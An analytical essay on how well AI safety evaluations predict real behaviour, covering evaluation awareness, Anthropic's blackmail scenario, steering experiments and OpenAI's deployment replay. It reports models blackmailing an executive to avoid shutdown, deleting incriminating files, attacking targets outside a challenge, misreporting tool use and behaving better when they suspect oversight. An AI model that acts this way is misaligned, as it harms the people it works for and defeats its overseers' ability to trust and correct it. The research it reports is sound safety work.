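*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a well-known test of this kind. The model plays "Alex", an assistant that monitors a fictional company's emails and can send messages without approval. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails show that an executive called Kyle will shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that has a different goal, and that Kyle is having an affair. Other emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody above him is reachable.

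The model receives all this as text, and its messages go to people who don't exist. A second model then reads each transcript and, with help from a simple text search, classifies it as blackmail or not. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs. When the testers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, none of the 16 models they tried blackmailed anyone. The testers had repeatedly rewritten the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, so the 96% rate doesn't predict behaviour in ordinary office work, just as the failure rates in Halden's complex accidents don't predict those in ordinary tube ruptures.

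A test of an AI model resembles a session in a training simulator in several ways, although this is only a comparison and the two fields have different evidence. A crew expects a fault, just as a model may recognise a test, and nothing real is at stake in either case. Crews have usually practised the accident, and models may have met similar scenarios in training. For example, one set of situations in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report that accompanied a 2025 model, closely resembled some that the company had used to train it.

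Scoring may matter even more for a model than for a crew scored by an instructor, because developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may then produce whatever graders reward whenever a situation looks graded. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by choosing a move using knowledge the character could not have. Operators do something similar when they read out every step for the examiner's benefit.

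A model could also behave worse if it believes the stakes are fictional. Threatening Kyle harms nobody if he is a character in a story, so a model that treats the test as fiction might follow the plot and threaten him. This would correspond to cavalier behaviour in a crew, while behaving well for the grader's benefit would correspond to policy response bias.

### Measuring recognition

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. The easiest way to look for it is to read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Testers usually have another model do the reading.

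Rates of stated awareness are now high in some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage. In Apollo's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists among the main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also reports a significant rise in stated awareness for Claude Sonnet 5.

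A model may say more often that it is being tested without having become better at telling tests from real use. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly, the model's ability to recognise tests was not especially high compared with that of earlier models, although it raised the subject unprompted increasingly often as training went on. Anthropic concludes that the ability may already have been present near the start of the later stages of training, and that training made it more prominent.

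A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so researchers look at its internal workings. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose activations anyone can inspect. They cite Needham and colleagues (2025) for the term "evaluation awareness" and for earlier evidence of it in such models. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction.

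Heidari and colleagues used the scores to distinguish an honesty test's prompts from real users' conversations. If you pick one of each at random, the test prompt gets the more test-like score over 70% of the time in every model, at the layer where the method works best, compared with 50% by chance. However, the two sets come from different collections and differ in subject and style. Some of the separation may come from those differences, which a model can represent without concluding that it is being tested.

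These scores also predict very little about what a model will write. The model that judged the answers found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 answers to the honesty test. The correlation between the internal score and the judge's rating never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a randomly chosen direction correlated with the rating at least as strongly. Either the direction captures something other than recognition of a test, or models seldom write that they recognise one.

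Unstated recognition would spoil an obvious remedy, which is to discard the runs in which the model says it is in a test and analyse the rest. Suppose that a model recognises the test in 90% of runs but says so in only 50%, and that it acts harmfully in 2% of the runs in which it recognises the test and 20% of those in which it doesn't. The model has still recognised the test in four-fifths of the runs that remain, and the harmful rate in them is

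0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

This rate is higher than the 3.8% for all runs together, but far below the 20% that the tester is trying to measure. In a later series of simulated deployments, Anthropic chose its main case studies from runs in which the model did not say it was being tested, and acknowledged that this was far from ruling out subtler forms of awareness.

### When the model says that the scenario is real

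To see whether Claude Opus 4 behaves differently when it recognises a test, Anthropic added a notice to the blackmail scenario. The notice stated that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and that it should first consider which. In 500 runs, the model said that the situation was real 107 times and blackmailed Kyle in 59 of those runs (55.1%). It said that it was in an evaluation 324 times and blackmailed him in 21 of those runs (6.5%). In the other 69 runs, it reached no conclusion.

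The scenario was the same in all 500 runs, so differences between scenarios cannot explain differences in the model's behaviour. Artificial scenarios tend to differ from realistic ones in more than how easily a model can recognise them as tests. Anthropic notes, in a passage quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, that its prompts place many important facts right next to each other. That could help the model recognise the test, but it also makes the opportunity for blackmail hard to miss. If testers scattered the same facts among hundreds of dull emails, the model might recognise the test less often and also overlook the affair, and either could change the blackmail rate.

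Even with a fixed scenario, the gap between 55.1% and 6.5% shows only a correlation, because the testers did not choose which verdict each run would reach. A run that happens to start cautiously may be more likely both to question the scenario and to reject blackmail, in which case the verdict would not be the cause of the gap. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action.

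The testers controlled the notice, so its effect is easier to interpret. In the two main versions of the scenario with a threat of replacement, Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86% and 96% of runs without the notice. With it, the rate was at most 30%, even if all 69 undecided runs ended in blackmail. Raising the question apparently made the model behave much better. This could be because the model then recognised the test, or because an instruction to stop and deliberate improves behaviour by itself. Testers could separate the two explanations by also trying a notice that asks the model to deliberate about something unrelated.

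Anthropic also thinks these figures suggest that Opus 4 normally took the scenario at face value unless someone raised the question of whether it was real, because the blackmail rate came close to its usual level only in runs where the model called the scenario real. Newer models raise that question themselves. Anthropic reports that models rarely take harmful actions when they say they are in a test, and it credits Schoen and colleagues (2025) with the same observation.

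### Suppressing recognition inside a model

Anthropic's researchers tried to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests directly. They collected 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to it. Ten were "features", patterns that a separate program had extracted and that appeared to represent ideas such as fake or suspicious content. The other four came from pairs of contrasting statements, such as one saying that the scenario that follows is fictional and another saying that it is real. While the model worked through a test, the researchers pushed its activations away from one of these directions at a time, a technique called steering.

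| Scenarios | Unaltered model: said it was a test | Unaltered model: harmful actions | Recognition suppressed: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave for its own benefit (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The steering experiment is better evidence of causation than the verdicts of Opus 4, because the researchers decided when to suppress recognition and kept the scenarios the same. Steering can damage a model's reasoning, which might be enough to cause misbehaviour. To check this, the researchers steered the model along ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model then stated its awareness of being tested somewhat less often but took no harmful actions. The check is weaker for the four directions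 made from contrasting statements, because the researchers did not adjust those to the same strength.

One of the chosen directions may also have represented good behaviour as well as recognition of a test. Suppressing it would then make the model behave worse even if recognition had no effect. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrasting statements do not mention good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. On the other hand, if suppression was incomplete, the full effect of recognition would be larger than 9%.

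In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and wrote nothing about a test. With one direction suppressed, it deleted them. The model may therefore have refused partly because it recognised a test without saying so, but one pair of runs is weak evidence. A larger analysis used 1,000 runs of an earlier version of the model without steering. Among the runs in which the model did not mention a test, those with stronger activity in the features linked to fiction and fakery were slightly less likely to end in harmful actions. The relationship was weak, and these features explain only a small part of the difference in outcomes between runs.

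Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, took harmful actions in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and over 40% of the second. Suppressing the most effective direction undid most of the newer model's improvement in the first set, but suppression undid only a small part of it in the second, even though the unaltered model had called every scenario there a test. A single correction for evaluation awareness would therefore be wrong for at least one of the sets.

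The researchers also steered the model during longer conversations, with another AI system improvising the other parts. In one of these, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". Normally it left the data alone. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data and wrote that doing so broke the rules. In most of the added misbehaviour, the model likewise went along with a harmful instruction or a leading situation. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test just makes its ethical principles more salient.

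Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models in the opposite direction, towards recognising tests, and the models then wrote about being in a test more often. The researchers measured only what the models wrote about tests, not whether they behaved any better.

No one knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have acted if the same situations had been real, so researchers can't check the steered results against its real behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* mentions a way around this, which is to deliberately train models to act differently in evaluations. Researchers then know the difference and can see whether steering reveals it.

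### Recognition that makes a test look worse

In the Anthropic experiments, models behaved better when they recognised a test. The UK's AI Security Institute found a case in which recognition might be associated with worse behaviour. It gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which the internet appeared to have been left accessible by accident. Other models simulated the network, so no real system was at risk. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more explicitly.

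Astra often considered in its chain of thought whether the environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. The institute doesn't yet know how far this affected what Astra did. If the model attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. But the institute points to earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. A model that is careless in simulations is therefore dangerous if it sometimes mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

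Recognising a test may make a model behave better or worse, depending on what it recognises. A model that realises it is being tested on whether it resists a temptation has a reason to resist, whereas one that notices only that the servers are fake has a reason to stop worrying about damage. If so, testers cannot assume that the real rate of harm is at least as high as the measured one.

### What a model reveals and a crew cannot

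Crews always know when they are in a simulator, so simulator sessions cannot show how they would behave without that knowledge. An AI model's recognition that it is being tested varies from run to run, and researchers can raise or lower it, so they can estimate its effect on behaviour from tests alone.

Let *r* be the share of test runs in which the model believes that it is in a test, and *s* the share of comparable situations in deployment in which it wrongly believes the same. Let *h*(test) and *h*(real) be its rates of harmful action when it believes each of these things. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

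rate in deployment − rate in the test = (*r* − *s*) × [*h*(real) − *h*(test)]

A crew always knows that it is in a simulator (*r* = 1) and almost never suspects a test in real operation (*s* ≈ 0), so the gap is *h*(real) − *h*(test), and the simulator can measure only *h*(test). For Opus 4, both can be estimated from the 431 runs in which the model gave a verdict on whether it was in a test. If we take its statements at face value, it believed that it was in a test in 75% of these runs, and the overall rate of blackmail was 18.6%. If it never suspected a test in deployment, the same scenario would lead to blackmail 55% of the time, about three times the overall rate in the test. If it suspected a test in half of the real cases, the figure would be 31%.

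The calculation assumes that the difference between 55.1% and 6.5% is caused by the model's belief about whether the scenario is real, but the 500 runs do not establish this. It also covers only one of the four differences between simulator and plant. A model that believes a test scenario is real may still meet situations in deployment that no tester has thought of.

The advantage over crews shrinks as models recognise tests more often. Anthropic had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 for its analysis of unsteered runs, because the final version produced too few runs without stated awareness of the test, and none in the research sabotage scenarios. If a model recognises every test, as a crew does, its ordinary test runs contain no information about *h*(real), and researchers have to rely on steering despite its uncertainties.

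Evaluation awareness has made it hard for outside evaluators to interpret low rates of misbehaviour. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Apollo Research could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. For GPT-6 Astra, Apollo found false data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because the model's awareness was high and only three days were allowed for testing. Heidari and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of an Anthropic model for the same reason.

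Anthropic is less pessimistic about Claude Sonnet 5. The model's activations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, but the company describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest. In the formula, *r* − *s* would be large and *h*(real) − *h*(test) small, so the test would still be a fair guide.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can also try to reduce *r* itself. After releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios needed to be more realistic, according to Futurism's *Out of Alignment*. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, the company also withheld the full figures for its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The suite consisted of many variants of three stories. The model often said that it recognised them, and Anthropic expected that it recognised the others without saying so.

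A second option is to use situations that contain nothing the model could recognise as a test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that the model's improvement was mostly genuine because it also appeared in tests where the model had little context and could have met an identical situation in deployment. This argument is strong for those tests, since *r* and *s* must be equal if the inputs are the same, but it applies less to elaborate scenarios such as the one with Kyle, which need a lot of context to work.

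OpenAI based its simulation on 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had GPT-6 Astra produce that turn again while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. To check realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and the replay side by side and asked which was real. Sol chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

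That is fairly close, but the judge was an older model than the one under test, and Astra may notice flaws that Sol misses. Astra stated awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI considers the side-by-side comparison more informative because the original work came from a mixture of models. Astra's rate is still well below the 41.1% in Apollo's scenarios, although the tasks were different.

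Replays, like plant records, are plentiful for common situations but almost absent for the extreme ones that worry people most, so testers will keep writing tests for those by hand. OpenAI wrote one such test, in which a model faces very hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a separate server that the testers had planted. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted servers in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether Astra's result shows better conduct or only recognition of the trap.

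OpenAI has a measure for this problem called "oversight gaming". A monitoring model reads the tested model's chain of thought and flags runs in which the tested model seems to have behaved well because of oversight that might be missing in deployment. OpenAI says this judgment does not establish causation, because it rests on interpreting what the model wrote. OpenAI also compares runs with metagaming to tests that a model has already seen in training, which is similar to the problem of a simulator crew that has rehearsed the accident.

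Realism may matter less for extreme situations than for ordinary ones, because a real emergency can also look like a test. If a real executive left evidence of an affair in the inbox of the system he was about to shut down, a model might well suspect a trick. Both *s* and *r* in the formula would then be high, and the test rate would be closer to the real rate than the model's frequent suspicions suggest. Anthropic expects refusals based on such suspicions to be rare in deployment, and considers it safer for a model to question an outlandish situation than to play along. But suspicion is not safer if the model takes the apparent unreality as permission to attack instead of a reason to refuse.

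## Whether AI evaluation scores predict results in real use

A test score can predict results in real use poorly even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. The test tasks may differ from the work people give the model, or they may have appeared in its training data. The grader may accept work that a user would reject. The company may test a different system from the one it releases. Simulators have similar problems, but researchers can more often measure the gap between test scores and results in real use for AI models.

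### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) usually score a model by running its code against unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right results. *Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compared this kind of score with a reviewer's judgment. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR ran the agent's code against the unit tests that the programmers had written for their own solutions, and the agent passed 38% of the time (95% interval, 19% to 57%).

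METR then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that the projects could have used without changes. Four had passed the unit tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing submission, so the agent had still done useful work. Four submissions are too few to estimate how often passing submissions are usable. Even if 53% were usable, a sample of four would contain no usable ones 5% of the time.

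A larger comparison in 2026 used maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed human solutions that the projects had accepted, and turned down 32% of those, so some of their rejections of AI code must reflect reviewers' inconsistency. The models' pass rate on the unit tests was 35 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate before adjusting for this inconsistency, and 24 points higher afterward, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 30 points.

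Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises code after a reviewer's comments. A team that sends a model's code back for revision may therefore get more from it than the acceptance rate indicates. The gap between test scores and acceptance rates may also be growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the standard error of 5.5 points makes this weak evidence. METR suggests a possible reason: developers train models on tasks that a program can score automatically, so the models may improve fastest at those.

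Automatic graders can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that unit tests, which programmers write to check one particular change, can reject a different solution that works. In the 2026 comparison, maintainers checked 27 tasks for valid code that had failed the tests and found it in only one.

The choice of tasks matters as well as the grading. METR could use only tasks that came with good unit tests, and these may be more clearly defined than most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a similar point about METR's original set of long tasks. None of the models METR plotted at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of those tasks, which was closer to real work.

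### AI help in a biology laboratory

When a person uses a model to do something, the result depends on the person as well as the model. AI companies test models' knowledge of biology partly because they worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on several of these tests. Götting and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of questions on the Virology Capabilities Test correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

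Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, and 76 to have the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

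Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not significant, but the trial cannot rule out that AI cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Both groups did much worse, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

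Other measures point weakly to a benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (*p* = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these are not independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A statistical model that combines all the tasks estimates a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

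The test results and the trial results can both be accurate. A biology test consists of precise questions written by experts, but a novice using a model has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it gives little information about current models, which are far more capable.

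Specialists in measurement would call this a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. The virology test may measure knowledge very well and still be a poor measure of how much a model would help a novice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found frequent weaknesses in how designers defined the ability being tested, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. The review did not compare scores with outcomes in real use, so it gives reasons to doubt the scores but does not estimate how wrong they are.

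### Items a model has already seen

A model that met a test's questions and answers in training may remember them. If it has memorised a quarter of the items and would solve 60% of the rest, its score is

0.25 + 0.75 × 60% = 70%

Two models of equal ability can therefore get different scores if one has seen more of the test. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer. In several of METR's runs, the agent found the original programmer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs.

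When a model may have been trained on a test's items, the usual remedy is to write new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had been trained on the items, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, which suggests that memorization was not the main reason for its lead. The same problem returns once a later model trains on text that discusses the new items.

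OpenAI ran Astra on these tests with special access that ordinary users don't get by default. That is appropriate for measuring the most the model can do, but the score would overstate what a member of the public could do with it.

### Voting questions and the developer interface

A dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a difference matters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that collected 151,872 answers to voters' common questions from seven AI services. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in the October results for questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors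 that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a report for the broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) writes that Anthropic objected that part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. A developer interface lets programmers send text to the model directly. The app that most people use can add instructions, web searches and warnings, so the same model may answer differently there. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. If "comparable" means within a few percentage points, the interface explains little of Claude's error rate.

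Researchers could easily test this by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same days. If the true error rates were 33% and 25%, about 500 questions on each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same days matters because the app was changing. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported on 17 October that Claude would start to answer questions about polling places and identification later that month, so an answer from early October might not match what a voter saw on election day.

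The overall error rate of 13.9% has the same weakness as an average over a training syllabus. It weights each service by how many answers the researchers collected from it, not by how many people use it. If most voters asked ChatGPT, the error rate they encountered would be closer to 10%.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid many of these problems by taking their test items from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this, with a method called "production evaluations" in an earlier version. The new model writes the next answer in old conversations, as in OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, but these conversations are a random sample of recent use of the current model. A grading model checks each answer for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as sexual content or lying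 about the use of a tool. The share of answers that show each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers apply the same grader to its real conversations and compare the rates.

Models seldom classify these replays as tests, although *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that replayed conversations contain traces of the model that wrote the earlier turns.

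For OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They fixed their forecasts for the last model, GPT-5.4, before looking at its real rates, though the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after its release. For the three earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

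OpenAI's older method uses challenging prompts, which are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent normal use. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replay did so 92% of the time for the same kinds of behaviour. One possible reason is that the prompts come from older models' failures, so a new model that fails just as often, but on different requests, would look better on them.

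For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared replay with the simplest forecast, that each rate will match the previous model's.

| Behaviours | Replay beat challenging prompts | Replay beat "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Real rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Across all 20 behaviours, replay was on average no more accurate than assuming no change. OpenAI emphasises the top row because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release. But a developer learns which rates have changed only after the release, so it cannot use replay for just those behaviours and the old rates for the others.

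The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In the notation used for simulators and plants, *k* was about 21 for this behaviour but typically between 0.67 and 1.5, so a single correction factor would not have worked here either.

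Williams and colleagues traced the error by having GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so they must have come from differences between the replay software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the software, but testing whether that was enough will require another forecast.

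### Rare events and new uses

Replay finds only failures common enough to appear in the sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing even one case, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten a day. OpenAI puts the practical detection limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

Testers could replay risky conversations at, say, 100 times their natural share, then correct for this by counting each failure in them as a hundredth of a failure. This works only if the testers know which conversations are risky. Failures in conversations that seem harmless would be as hard to find as before.

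Old conversations also lack requests that people make only once a model can fulfil them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a rough measure of this problem. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with recent OpenAI models. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, a surprisingly small gap for conversations two or three years old. But for six behaviours connected with agents, such as misreporting completed work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. People seldom asked chatbots to carry out long tasks with tools in 2023. Today's conversations may be just as poor a guide to the new kinds of requests people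 make of the next models.

### What a score can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. What a developer can infer from a score depends on which step the score has to support.

One possible step in the argument is that the model cannot help with something dangerous. A test that exaggerates real ability does little harm here, because a model that fails written questions about virology is unlikely to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Leading models had passed such questions by mid-2025, so a developer needed evidence like the trial by Hong and colleagues. The relevant result from that trial is the upper limit of 2.6, not the absence of a significant difference. Even that limit applies only to novices using those models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results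 as a worst case. A weak test set-up can also undermine this argument. METR used a basic agent and expects that a better one could do more, so a low score might reflect the tester's software rather than the model's limits.

Another step is that harmful behaviour is rare enough. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced no action at the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. With no cases in that many tasks, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below

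3 / 54,218 ≈ 1 in 18,000

This assumes that the monitor catches every case and that the replay matches real use. If the monitor catches half, the limit is one in 9,000. If the replay understates the rate as much as it did for calculator hacking, the limit is about one in 860. To support a claim of less than one in a million with the same allowance for understatement, OpenAI would need 63 million replays without a single case.

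A developer can more easily argue that a new model is safer than the one it replaces. On the same tasks, Astra had 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons. An error in the replay that changed both counts by the same proportion would not affect the ratio. However, flags for searching for passwords and other credentials increased even though the total fell, so the developer would need to make the argument separately for each behaviour that matters. The comparison also gives little reassurance if the older model had a poor record.

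### Field data from AI and from plants

AI companies have far better field data on common behaviours than nuclear analysts do. The Korean plant study had only ten errors and an estimate of how many opportunities there were for error. OpenAI can count both errors and opportunities in hundreds of thousands of conversations, using the same grader before and after release, so it can calculate *k* for each behaviour. Nobody has managed to do this for control-room crews.

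Williams and colleagues' data exclude business customers, the developer interface, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. Their graders also need to read a model's reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and future models may reason less openly. The records also go out of date quickly, because a company may replace a model within months, whereas a reactor may run for decades with much the same controls. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. Outside researchers cannot see the private logs and must rely on collections such as WildChat.

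Plant records show the reactor's behaviour better than the operators' actions, while chat logs contain everything the model wrote but usually not what happened next, such as whether a voter missed a deadline or a program failed a month later. For code, companies could capture some of these outcomes by recording whether users keep, rewrite or delete what the model produces. That would extend the comparison with maintainers from 95 benchmark tasks to ordinary work.
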